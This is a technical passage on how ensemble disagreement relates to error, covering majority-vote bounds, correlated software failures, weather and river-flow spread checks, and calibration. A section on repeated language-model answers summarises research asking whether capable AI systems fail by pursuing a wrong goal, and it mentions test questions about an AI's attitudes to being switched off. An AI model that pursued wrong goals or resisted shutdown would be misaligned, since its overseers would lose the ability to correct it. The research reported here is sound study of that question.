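The identity follows from counting the wrong answers that two members give to one input. There are none if both are right, two if both are wrong, and exactly one if they disagree, because one of the two possible answers must be right. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) points out that these three cases cover every possibility. The expected number of wrong answers is therefore the disagreement rate plus twice the joint error. It is also twice the average member error, so the average member error equals the joint error plus half the disagreement rate.

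Suppose three members answer A, A and B. Two of the three pairs disagree, so half the disagreement rate is 1/3. If A is right, no pair is wrong together, and the average member error is 1/3. If B is right, the two members who said A are wrong together, so the joint error is 1/3 and the average member error is 2/3.

The ambiguity identity also applies to right-or-wrong answers. If we code the two answers as 0 and 1, and a share W of the members is wrong on an input, the members' average squared error is W. Their mean misses the truth by W, so its squared error is W². The ambiguity is the difference, W(1 − W). If we draw two members at random with replacement, W² is the chance that both are wrong, and W(1 − W) is half the chance that they disagree. The identity doesn't conflict with Theorem 10, because W² is the squared error of the share of votes, not the error of the majority vote.

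The disagreement rate can be measured without labels, and half of that rate is a lower bound on the average member error. Germain and colleagues prove a tighter bound. If the average member error is R, the disagreement rate can't exceed 2R(1 − R), so members that disagree on 20% of inputs must have an average error of at least 11.3%. The same inequality allows average errors up to 88.7%, so it doesn't give a useful upper bound.

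PAC-Bayes researchers mostly want to bound the error of the vote. A majority vote can be wrong only where at least half the members are wrong, so its error is at most twice the average member error. It is also at most four times the joint error, though *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) notes that this says nothing once the joint error exceeds 1/4. Lacasse and colleagues found a bound that uses the disagreement rate d as well. In the form that Germain and colleagues give, the error of the vote is at most

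1 − (1 − 2R)² / (1 − 2d)

whenever R is below 1/2. If exactly 40% of the members are wrong on every input, the vote is always right. Doubling the average error gives a bound of 80%, and four times the joint error gives 64%. But d is 0.48 here, and the formula gives a bound of zero.

Germain and colleagues compared these quantities on several two-class data sets, using votes among very simple classifiers that each used a single variable. Disagreement alone had no clear relation to the vote's error, but the formula that combines it with the average error tracked the vote's error almost linearly. Unlabelled inputs can therefore help by giving a precise value for d, but R still has to come from labelled ones. Joint error and disagreement are still used for this purpose, for example in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026).

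### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The joint error depends on how often members are wrong on the same inputs. Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they considered running several separately written versions of a critical program and voting on their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

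Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams don't guarantee this. The key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it, is that some inputs are more difficult than others. Let t be the error probability of an input, which is the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this function the intensity of coincident errors. Two independently drawn programs both fail on the input with probability t². Averaged over inputs, the rate of joint failure is

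E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on a random input with probability (E[t])², where t is the probability that a program fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of t, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. In practice, therefore, programs fail together more often than independence implies, even if their authors never communicate.

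John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. In a questionnaire, the programmers largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect if difficulty lies partly in the inputs. The experiment covered only one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere, but the result is strong evidence against assuming independence without a test.

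### How many errors another member contradicts

The same model applies to any ensemble whose members are independent draws from one source, such as networks that differ only in their random seeds. The contradicted share is the fraction of members' wrong answers that at least one other member contradicts. Assume for now that there are only two possible answers. A member is wrong on an input with probability t, and a second member is also wrong with probability t, independently of the first. The members' errors occur at a rate of E[t], and a second member repeats them at a rate of E[t²]. One further member therefore contradicts a share

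1 − E[t²]/E[t]

of a member's errors. If it repeats exactly half of them, the disagreement rate equals the average error rate.

All M members are wrong together at a rate of E[t^M], so the contradicted share is 1 − E[t^M]/E[t]. As M grows, t^M shrinks to zero for every t below 1 but stays at 1 if t = 1. A large enough ensemble will therefore contradict any error except those its members always make.

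Take 100 inputs:

- 80 with t = 0, which every member gets right;
- 10 with t = 0.6, which a member gets wrong 60% of the time;
- 10 with t = 1, which every member gets wrong.

A member makes 16 errors on average, 6 on the inputs with t = 0.6 and 10 on those with t = 1, so the average member error is 16%. A second member contradicts 40% of the 6 errors and none of the 10, which is 2.4 of the 16 errors, or 15%. An unlimited number of members would contradict all 6, or 37.5% of the 16.

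| Members | Contradicted share | Inputs with every member wrong | Inputs with a wrong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 15% | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 24% | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| 11 | 37% | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Unlimited | 37.5% | 10 | 20 |

(With two members, a coin toss breaks ties.) The vote gets worse as the ensemble grows because most members are wrong on the ten inputs with t = 0.6. A single member gets four of these right on average, but a large vote gets none right. All the diversity in this ensemble is "bad", and it adds 4 percentage points to the average member error of 16%. Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which several versions of a program do better than one, and this example shows why one is needed. Voting helps on inputs with t below 1/2 and hurts on inputs with t between 1/2 and 1, so the overall result depends on how many inputs are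 of each kind.

The large vote is wrong on 20 inputs, and some members dissent on half of these. The contradicted share is 37.5% rather than 50% because it counts members' errors, and an input with t = 0.6 counts as one wrong vote but only as 0.6 of a member's error. With the answers coded as 0 and 1, the squared-error accounting gives a visible share of 15% in a large ensemble, the same as the share of errors that one further member contradicts. It is below 37.5% because it measures how often pairs of members differ, whereas an error counts as contradicted even if only one member in a thousand disagrees with it.

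The average member error doesn't determine any of these figures. The next table compares the example with two other sets of 100 inputs on which members also make 16 errors on average.

| Error probabilities | Contradicted by one further member | Contradicted by unlimited members | Wrong votes, unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 on every input | 84% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 on 10 inputs, 1 on 10, 0 on the rest | 15% | 37.5% | 20 |
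| 1 on 16 inputs, 0 on the rest | 0% | 0% | 16 |

If all inputs are equally difficult, one more member disagrees with 84% of the errors, the most possible at this error rate. If all members make the same errors, no member disagrees with any of them.

Improving the members can also lower the contradicted share. Suppose the developers investigate every disagreement and correct the members until they all get the ten inputs with t = 0.6 right. The average member error falls from 16% to 10%, but the remaining errors are all on inputs with t = 1, where every member is wrong, so the contradicted share falls from 37.5% to zero. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

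The value of t also depends on what varies between members. The depot misdates one district's deliveries in one out of five batches of records, so t is 0.2 if each model trains on its own batch. If all models train on the same batch, t is 1 when that batch is faulty and 0 otherwise. Using t = 0.2 in the formula would then be a mistake, because the models are independent only given the shared batch.

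### More than two possible answers

If a question has many possible answers, two members can both be wrong and still disagree. Only errors that give the same wrong answer then stay hidden. The identity for the average member error becomes

½ · disagreement rate + rate of the same wrong answer + ½ · rate of different wrong answers.

The last term is there because two members that give different wrong answers make two errors but count as one disagreement. Half the disagreement rate is still a lower bound on the average member error.

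Let t_1, t_2 and so on be the probabilities of the various wrong answers to an input, which add up to t. Two members give the same wrong answer with probability Σ t_j², where the sum runs over the wrong answers. One further member therefore contradicts a share

1 − E[Σ t_j²]/E[t]

of the errors. For M members, M replaces the exponent 2. An input with t = 1 can now produce disagreement, provided that the members don't all settle on the same wrong answer.

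Suppose each of the 20 difficult inputs in the example has two equally likely wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 0.3 on the inputs with t = 0.6 and 0.5 on those with t = 1. One more member now contradicts 57.5% of the errors instead of 15%, and unlimited members contradict all of them. A large vote also gets only 10 inputs wrong instead of 20, because the right answer now receives 40% of the votes on the inputs with t = 0.6, while each wrong answer receives 30%.

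The average member error is still 16%, so the whole improvement comes from how the wrong answers are distributed. If one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, perhaps because it is a common misconception, a question with many possible answers behaves almost like one with two. A multiple-choice format also limits how much errors can scatter. With four options, only three are wrong, so two members that are both wrong pick the same one at least a third of the time, even if all three are equally tempting.

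With free-text answers, someone must also decide which answers count as the same. "1941" and "December 1941" don't contradict each other, but a character-by-character comparison would record a disagreement. That would raise the measured disagreement rate without exposing any error.

### When right answers draw dissent

The contradicted share is the largest fraction of members' errors that a check for dissent could catch. It counts only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the check would raise a false alarm because a member contradicted a right answer.

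When there are only two possible answers and two members disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either one. So if a user flags one member's answers whenever a second member of the same kind contradicts them, half of the flags will be false alarms on right answers. In the original example, the two members disagree on an average of 4.8 of the 100 inputs, so 2.4 of the flags catch errors and 2.4 are false alarms.

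A larger ensemble contradicts more errors but may also contradict many more right answers. Change the example slightly, so that members occasionally slip on the 80 easy inputs and t is 0.05 there instead of 0. The average member error rises from 16% to 20%. With eleven members, the contradicted share is now 50%, up from 37%, because nearly all of the additional errors are contradicted. Yet flagging every input on which at least one of the eleven members dissents gives the following result:

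| | Inputs | Wrong votes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dissent | 44.5 | 7.5 | 17% |
| Unanimous | 55.5 | 10.0 | 18% |

Even though half of the members' individual errors draw a dissent, disagreement is useless for finding wrong votes, because the vote is about as likely to be wrong where the members agree as where they don't. Adding members makes this worse. In an unlimited ensemble, each of the 90 inputs with t below 1 draws at least one dissent, and the only unanimous answers are the ten that every member gets wrong.

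Counting the dissents works much better than checking whether there are any. If the user flags only inputs on which at least three of the eleven members dissent, about ten inputs are flagged, and the vote is wrong on roughly 64% of them. On the easy inputs, three members are rarely wrong at once. But a threshold that suits these 100 inputs may not suit others, and choosing a good one requires some labels or a good idea of how t varies. No threshold would flag the ten inputs with t = 1, which account for more than half of the wrong votes.

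## Whether disagreement can predict errors it does not contain

In the last example, no threshold on the number of dissents could flag the ten inputs that every member gets wrong. But disagreement can be higher where the shared error is larger, as it was in Zerhoudi's comparison of language models' survey estimates. Whether this happens depends on how the members' answers relate to the truth, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

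### What outputs alone can't bound

The argument has three premises:

1. Any disagreement score is a function of the members' outputs, so identical outputs always give the same score.
2. Identical outputs are compatible with different truths. The members who predicted 8, 10 and 15 could have been forecasting a value of 12 or of 20.
3. The error that remains after averaging depends on the truth. The squared error of their mean was 1 in one case and 81 in the other.

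So no score can equal the remaining error in both cases. An upper bound that holds in both must be at least 81, and since the truth could also be 100 or 1,000, no finite bound is safe. For right-or-wrong answers, the only safe upper bound on the vote's error rate is 100%. Rankings have the same problem, because the members may disagree more about one parcel route than about another even when their mean is exactly right for the first and far off for the second.

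Adding members, unlabelled inputs or the members' own confidence scores doesn't help predict errors that don't show up as disagreement, because the correct answers could be different while all of these stayed the same. Training labels constrain the correct answers only for the training examples, unless we assume something about how new inputs resemble old ones.

The second premise requires only that several truths are possible, so we can still assume that some are more likely than others. If the truth is rarely far from the members' mean when they agree, disagreement will predict error on average. The argument allows this assumption, but it also implies that we can't check it with outputs alone.

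*Disagreement discrepancy* gives an upper bound on a classifier's error on new, unlabelled data, under an explicit assumption. It trains a second classifier to agree with the first on labelled data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The bound is the first classifier's error on the labelled data, plus the difference between the two disagreement rates and an allowance for sampling. It holds if the true labels don't differ from the first classifier's answers by more than the second classifier's answers do.

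*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three versions of this bound. For a CIFAR-10 classifier on a second set of similar photographs, the error was 9.3% and the bounds were 14.9%, 19.4% and 28.7%. Deliberate perturbations of the photographs, at an attack rate of 50%, raised the error to 35.7%, but the bounds hardly changed, so all three were too low. On photographs with simulated frost, the loosest bound, at 51.9%, stayed above the error under the same attack. Such attacks are an extreme case, but they show that the error can almost quadruple with little change in the bound.

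### When the truth behaves like one more member

Weather forecasters often make a stronger assumption. They run a forecast many times, for example from slightly different starting conditions, and aim for an ensemble in which the actual weather is statistically indistinguishable from another member. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, which means that swapping the actual weather with any member leaves the joint distribution of the weather and the members unchanged.

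Exchangeability determines the expected error of the mean. Let 2D be the expected squared difference between two members. A member must then also differ from the truth by 2D on average, so the average member error is 2D. As shown earlier, members that differ by this much have an expected ambiguity of (1 − 1/M)D. The ambiguity identity then gives

ensemble error = 2D − (1 − 1/M)D = (1 + 1/M)D.

The sample variance, S² = Σ (f_i − f̄)²/(M − 1), has expected value D. So

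E[(f̄ − y)²] = (1 + 1/M) · E[S²].

For the predictions 8, 10 and 15, S² is 26/2 = 13, and the formula gives an expected squared error of 17.3. The formula holds only on average over many forecasts.

Under this assumption, the visible share is (1 − 1/M)/2, which approaches 50% as the ensemble grows. The outputs alone would not be enough to determine this share.

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) states that the spread should equal the error of the mean times √((M − 1)/(M + 1)), which is the same relation with the spread computed using divisor M instead of M − 1. Corrections for M are necessary because the mean of a finite ensemble differs by chance from the mean of an unlimited one, as *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) explains. With ten members, the root-mean-square error should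 exceed the spread by only about 5%, according to a calculation in *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023).

### How the spread-error check fails

Forecasters can test the relation between spread and error because they later observe the actual weather. They divide the spread, corrected for ensemble size, by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean, and expect a ratio of 1. Developers of AI weather models use the same check, for example in *GenCast* (2023) and *FourCastNet 3* (2025). They usually take a ratio below 1 to mean that the members are too similar.

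But a bias common to all members also lowers the ratio, as does measurement error in the observations. For the five parcel models, the expected sample variance is 4, so the formula gives an ensemble error of 1.2 · 4 = 4.8. The actual expected error is 6.8, so the ratio is √(4.8/6.8) = 0.84. Forecasters could bring the ratio to 1 by making the members more erratic, without removing any of the bias.

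An ensemble can also pass the check for the wrong reasons. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, list what exchangeability requires of averages, variances and covariances:

- the members and the truth have the same long-run mean;
- they have the same long-run variance;
- two members vary together as much as a member and the truth do.

The check can't detect a violation of the variance condition if a violation of the covariance condition offsets it. Suppose that temperature's departure from its normal value is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, each with variance 1. Every member of a large ensemble doubles the predictable part and adds its own random deviation with variance 2. The squared error of the ensemble mean averages 2, with 1 from the exaggeration and 1 from the unpredictable part. The spread is also 2, so the ensemble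 passes the check.

| Predictable departure | Spread (variance) | Expected squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 2 | 1 |
| 2 degrees | 2 | 5 |
| Average over all days | 2 | 2 |

The spread is right on average, but too large on ordinary days and much too small on unusual ones. Dirkson and Buehner consider this kind of failure plausible in operational weather forecasts. They note that forecasting centres often tune their ensembles using only the spread-error relation, which can improve that relation while making the forecasts worse.

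### River flows beyond the record

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of river flow. They trained ten neural networks of the same design on the same daily records, from 1980 to 2005, for 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. For 2013 to 2022, Gallant and Wilson compared the standard deviation of the errors with the ensemble's corrected spread. They first subtracted the average error within each group of days, so a constant bias within a group could not account for the result.

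The errors were 2.1 times as large as the spread implied at ordinary flows, and 4.3 times as large for the top tenth of forecast flows. On the 603 catchment-days when a river exceeded its highest flow in the training period, they were 18 times as large, or over 300 times in squared terms. The figures for those days probably overstate the problem somewhat, because selecting days by observed flow favours days when the flow was far from the networks' forecasts, and because gauges are less accurate at extreme flows. But the problem also appears when days are grouped by forecast flow, and it affected nearly every catchment.

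Despite this, the spread ranked the forecasts well by error. Removing the forecasts with the largest spread first reduced the error of the rest almost as fast as removing those with the largest actual errors. But sorting by the size of the forecast flow worked nearly as well. Disagreement and errors can both be larger when the flow is high, which may be most of the reason the spread predicts the error.

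Disagreement can predict an error it doesn't contain when a third variable drives both. The relation lasts only as long as that variable affects both in a similar way. Here the error grew faster than the spread, so no constant factor could have corrected the spread at every flow.

### Disagreement that equals the test error

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers on separate data sets of the same size and found that the two classifiers' disagreement rate nearly equalled their error rate. This is surprising because two classifiers with an error rate of 10% could in principle disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs.

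Nakkiran and Bansal proved the relation for nearest-neighbour classifiers under a regularity condition. Such a classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. If that example is similar enough, its label is effectively another draw from the same distribution as the true label. Comparing two classifiers is then equivalent to comparing a classifier with the true label, because both compare two draws from that distribution. The true label therefore behaves like one more member's prediction, as in the weather ensembles.

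*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks nearly satisfy the relation even when they train on the same data. The table gives the paper's averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

| What differs between the networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
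| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

If the disagreement rate equals the average error rate and there are only two possible answers, a second network contradicts exactly half of a network's errors. This is because the average error rate is half the disagreement rate plus the rate at which both networks are wrong. With ten possible answers, equal rates mean that the second network contradicts at least half of the errors, because two networks can also give different wrong answers. The rates in the table imply that a second network contradicts at least 52% of the errors if the networks differ in both data and starting weights, and at least 46% if they differ only in starting weights.

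The match holds across the whole test set, not for each photograph. On many photographs the networks disagreed more often than they erred, and on many others less often. Jiang and colleagues explain why these differences might cancel.

### Calibration and the errors it rules out

They explain this by calibration. Suppose an ensemble has an unlimited number of networks, and on every input in a certain group, 70% of them answer A and 30% answer B. The ensemble is calibrated on this group if A is right for 70% of the inputs and B for the other 30%. Two random networks disagree with probability 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42. A random network errs with probability 0.3 where A is right and 0.7 where B is right, so its average error is 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.7, also 0.42. In general, if a share q of the networks answers A and the ensemble is calibrated, both rates are 2q(1 − q).

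If the ensemble is calibrated at every value of q, the error and disagreement rates are equal over the whole test set. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of answers and to calibration that holds only on average across them. They also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of calibration error. In practice, that bound was loose. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, the gap was 0.030 and the bound was 0.098.

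Calibration is a demanding assumption where all networks agree (q = 1), because it requires the unanimous answer to be right every time, which rules out the errors that every member makes. The earlier example with 100 inputs violates this assumption, since the unanimous answer is wrong on ten of the 90 inputs where t = 0 or t = 1. The average member error is 16%, but two members disagree on only 4.8% of the inputs on average, so the disagreement rate would underestimate the error by more than two thirds.

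Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which defeats the purpose of estimating the error without them. Kirsch and Gal had raised this objection in an early draft of *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022). They also observe that the disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities. On this view, the theorem comes close to restating its assumption, because an ensemble with calibrated predictions already predicts its error correctly.

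Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be taken for granted by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both, calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee therefore weakens when members disagree more or the data differ from the training set, which is when users need it most.

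Their results are still consistent with the empirical relation, because the test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal conclude that something other than these calibration measures must explain the relation. Jiang and colleagues had also found that it held under some changes of image style, such as from photographs to paintings, but not others. Without labels, a user can't tell whether it still holds after a given change.

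### Bias and variance rising together

An average over a test set doesn't help to find individual errors. To find them, disagreement would have to rise and fall with the shared error across inputs. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) report in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* that this happens, at least for part of the data.

They trained many networks of the same design and measured two quantities for each test photograph. The variance was the mean squared distance of the networks' predicted probabilities from their average. The squared bias was the squared distance between that average and the label, coded as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. On correctly classified photographs, the two were about equal. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in all four combinations of network and data set they analysed. The pattern also appeared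 when the networks differed only in their random seeds.

On misclassified photographs, the squared bias was larger than the variance. A user who can't tell which photographs the networks have misclassified therefore doesn't know when the equality applies. Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate the error on individual unlabelled examples, but their results indicate that these estimates would be too low for misclassified examples.

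Calibration again partly explains this, but only for averages. Suppose that members are always certain and that 90% of them give one answer and 10% the other. The variance of the probability they give to the right answer is 0.09 whether the majority or the minority is right. Its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 if the majority is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if the minority is. In a calibrated ensemble, the majority is right nine times out of ten, so the average squared bias is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.81 = 0.09. This equals the variance, although the two differ by a factor of nine on every input. Calibration alone therefore can't explain a match on the correctly classified photographs.

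Chen and colleagues also derive an approximate match from a model of how networks represent images internally. They assume that a test photograph's representation scatters randomly around that of its true class. This assumption leaves out photographs that every network places near the same wrong class, which are the ones that matter most here.

The finding has other limits. The match was absent in the smallest networks and became clearer as the networks grew. It largely disappeared when Chen and colleagues used the bias and variance of cross-entropy instead of squared loss. All their experiments used images. The plot's logarithmic scale also makes the match look closer than it is, because the same vertical distance represents a larger absolute difference when the bias is large.

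### Newer tests with language models

Evidence from language models is less direct, since few researchers have tested these relations on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which analyses 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM benchmarks, allows a rough comparison. For a typical pair from different companies, its regressions give an agreement rate of 69% on all questions, 24% where at least one model is wrong and 60% where both are. These rates imply an average error of about 29%, close to the disagreement rate of 31%.

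The averages imply this, but it may not hold for a particular pair. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of models with over 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Two models that disagree on 16% of the questions could both have an error rate of 10%, or of nearly 40%.

A disagreement score is also worth computing only if it adds information beyond a single model's own uncertainty. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested this with copies of a small language model whose weights were stored at different precisions. The entropy of one copy's answer separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure of disagreement with a less precise copy scored 0.684, a difference well within the margin of error. Reordering the answer options to the same question produced more useful disagreement.

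The second copy's precision also affected what the disagreement measured. The copies disagreed more where the original was uncertain if the second copy had 6-bit weights, but more where the original was confident if it had 3-bit weights, probably because the disagreement then mostly reflected damage to the second copy.

Disagreement can also predict ambiguity in the question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models classify texts that people had also classified. The models disagreed much more on texts that divided the human annotators. In the more reliable data sets, the models' agreement with a further human annotator fell from about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed to 0.66 on texts where they didn't. Some of that fall is not model error, because the human label on an ambiguous text is uncertain too. Sending such texts to a single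 human checker may therefore only add another opinion.

### Learning the errors from labels

With labels, one can directly estimate the part of the error that disagreement misses. In *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) propose training a second model to predict the first model's errors. They want to estimate the excess risk, which is the expected loss at an input minus the noise. Under squared loss, this is the squared distance between the prediction and the best possible one, so it includes bias.

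The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the main model on labelled examples that it did not train on, and record its loss on each.
2. Train an error predictor to estimate that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

Suppose the parcel models all forecast 12 days for a route on which deliveries take 9 or 11 days with equal probability, so their disagreement is zero. Their squared errors on held-out deliveries are 9 and 1, so the error predictor learns an expected loss of 5. Subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves the squared bias, 4.

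The noise estimate can come from repeated measurements of the same input, such as repeat laboratory experiments. If no estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero, which makes the result an upper estimate of the excess risk. They can still use it to rank inputs if the noise doesn't vary much from one input to another.

The error predictor can still use disagreement by taking the ensemble's variance as one of its inputs, along with a measure of how common similar examples were in training. It then learns from the labels how much error a given amount of disagreement implies. The river-flow networks needed a different correction at each level of flow, and an error predictor could in principle learn those corrections from past errors.

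Lahlou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for a deep ensemble. Both scored 0.933 at separating the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. In another test, on the effects of drug combinations, an ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while DEUP's estimates had the right order of magnitude. DEUP's gain in ranking is modest, so the stronger argument for it is that it can correct the size of the error estimates.

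Lahlou and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much computing as training an ensemble of five networks. The need for labels can be a bigger drawback, because examples set aside for the error predictor are not available to train the main model. When labels arrive gradually, each new example can be used first to test the current model and then as training data. With a fixed data set, cross-validation can supply the held-out errors, as it did for Krogh and Vedelsby.

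An error predictor also makes errors. It has had no chance to learn about a kind of mistake that appears on new inputs but was absent from the labelled examples. And where the labels contain the same mistake as the predictions, it will learn that the loss is zero.

Estimating only the average error takes far fewer labels. In the example with an average member error of 16%, labeling 400 randomly chosen inputs and checking one random member's answer to each would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

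## Repeated answers from one language model

When repeated answers from one language model serve as an ensemble, the members all come from the same weights. They differ only because of random sampling, and because of the prompt if the user varies it.

The expected answer is now an average over samples from one fixed model. If the model gives the same wrong date for a treaty in every sample, the error is bias, even if a second training run would have produced a model that gives the right date. Independent samples from the same model and prompt share no variance, so r is zero and the visible share approaches s²/(v + b² + s²) as the number of samples grows.

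### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured almost exactly this quantity in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal (bias) or by behaving erratically (variance). Their measure, error-incoherence, is the sum of the variances over a set of questions divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between samples.

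The models tested were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (repairing real software, with unit tests to check the result) and questions about an AI's attitudes to things like being switched off. Each question got at least 30 samples. At 30 samples, the factor 1 − 1/M is about 0.97, so the finite number of samples hardly matters.

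On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, three samples per prompt. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt. A user who repeats a single prompt wouldn't see that part of the variance, because all the answers would share the same prompt's effect.

For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues used squared error on each unit test. As with other right-or-wrong answers, a test that fails in a share t of the runs has an error of t and a variance of t(1 − t), so its variance share is 1 − t, the test's pass rate. Over many tests, the variance share is 1 − E[t²]/E[t], which is the share of failures where one further run would pass the same test. For multiple-choice questions, they used the cross-entropy decomposition with the normalised geometric mean.

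Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning before it answered, and split them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the models and tasks they measured. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, where length meant the number of actions, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply. In a summary of the work, they say their most robust finding is that variance dominates the errors on long tasks.

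Models also reason longer on harder questions, so length could simply reflect difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher among the longer answers. Telling models to reason for longer, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

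A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers another explanation for why longer answers to the same question show more of their error as disagreement. A long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to conclusions about what makes models erratic, but it doesn't affect the measurement itself.

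The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, another open-weight family, but not in Llama 3.

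RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups. He also objects to the name, since a model whose tiny error is nearly all variance would count as highly incoherent. A reply from the paper's side agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The summary describes the relation between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, which fits the results better than a claim that error-incoherence generally rises with intelligence.

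### What happens if some labels are wrong

The calculation assumes there is no noise, such as wrong labels. Labels that mark right answers as wrong lower the measured share of variance, which could affect the trend with length.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and two questions in each group have wrong labels. The model errs in 20% of its samples on ten of the easy questions and fifty of the hard ones. It always answers the rest correctly, including the mislabeled ones. With correct labels and squared error, variance would make up 80% of the error in both groups. With the wrong labels, it makes up 40% in the easy group and 67% in the hard group. The wrong labels lower the share more in the easy group because the model makes fewer real errors there.

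Wrong labels alone could therefore produce a rise as questions get harder. They couldn't as easily explain the difference between short and long answers to the same questions, because the labels are the same for both.

### One question, nine answers

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-measured the trend with model size in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and traced a problem to the form of the answers. In the experiments with open-weight models, each sample was a single letter. Hägele and colleagues treated it as a forecast that gives the chosen option a probability of almost 1 and every other option about 10⁻¹². They didn't use a probability of zero because its logarithm is undefined.

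Take a question with options A, B and C, where A is right. The model answers A eight times and B once.

- Each A has a loss of almost zero, and the B has a loss of −ln 10⁻¹², or 27.6. The average loss is 27.6/9 = 3.07.
- The average log-probability is −3.07 for A, −24.6 for B and −27.6 for C. After rescaling, the geometric mean gives A a probability of almost exactly 1.
- The central forecast is therefore right and the bias is practically zero, so the whole loss of 3.07 counts as variance.

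A model that gives the right answer, A, eight times out of nine has an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum. If the model instead answers B eight times and A once, the average loss is 24.6 and the central forecast puts almost all its probability on B. The variance is 3.07 in both cases, but in the second the bias is 21.5, so error-incoherence is 0.125.

Graham and colleagues ran four such cases through the original code. The last column applies squared error to the same votes.

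| Votes for A (right), B, C | Error-incoherence, cross-entropy | Variance share, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
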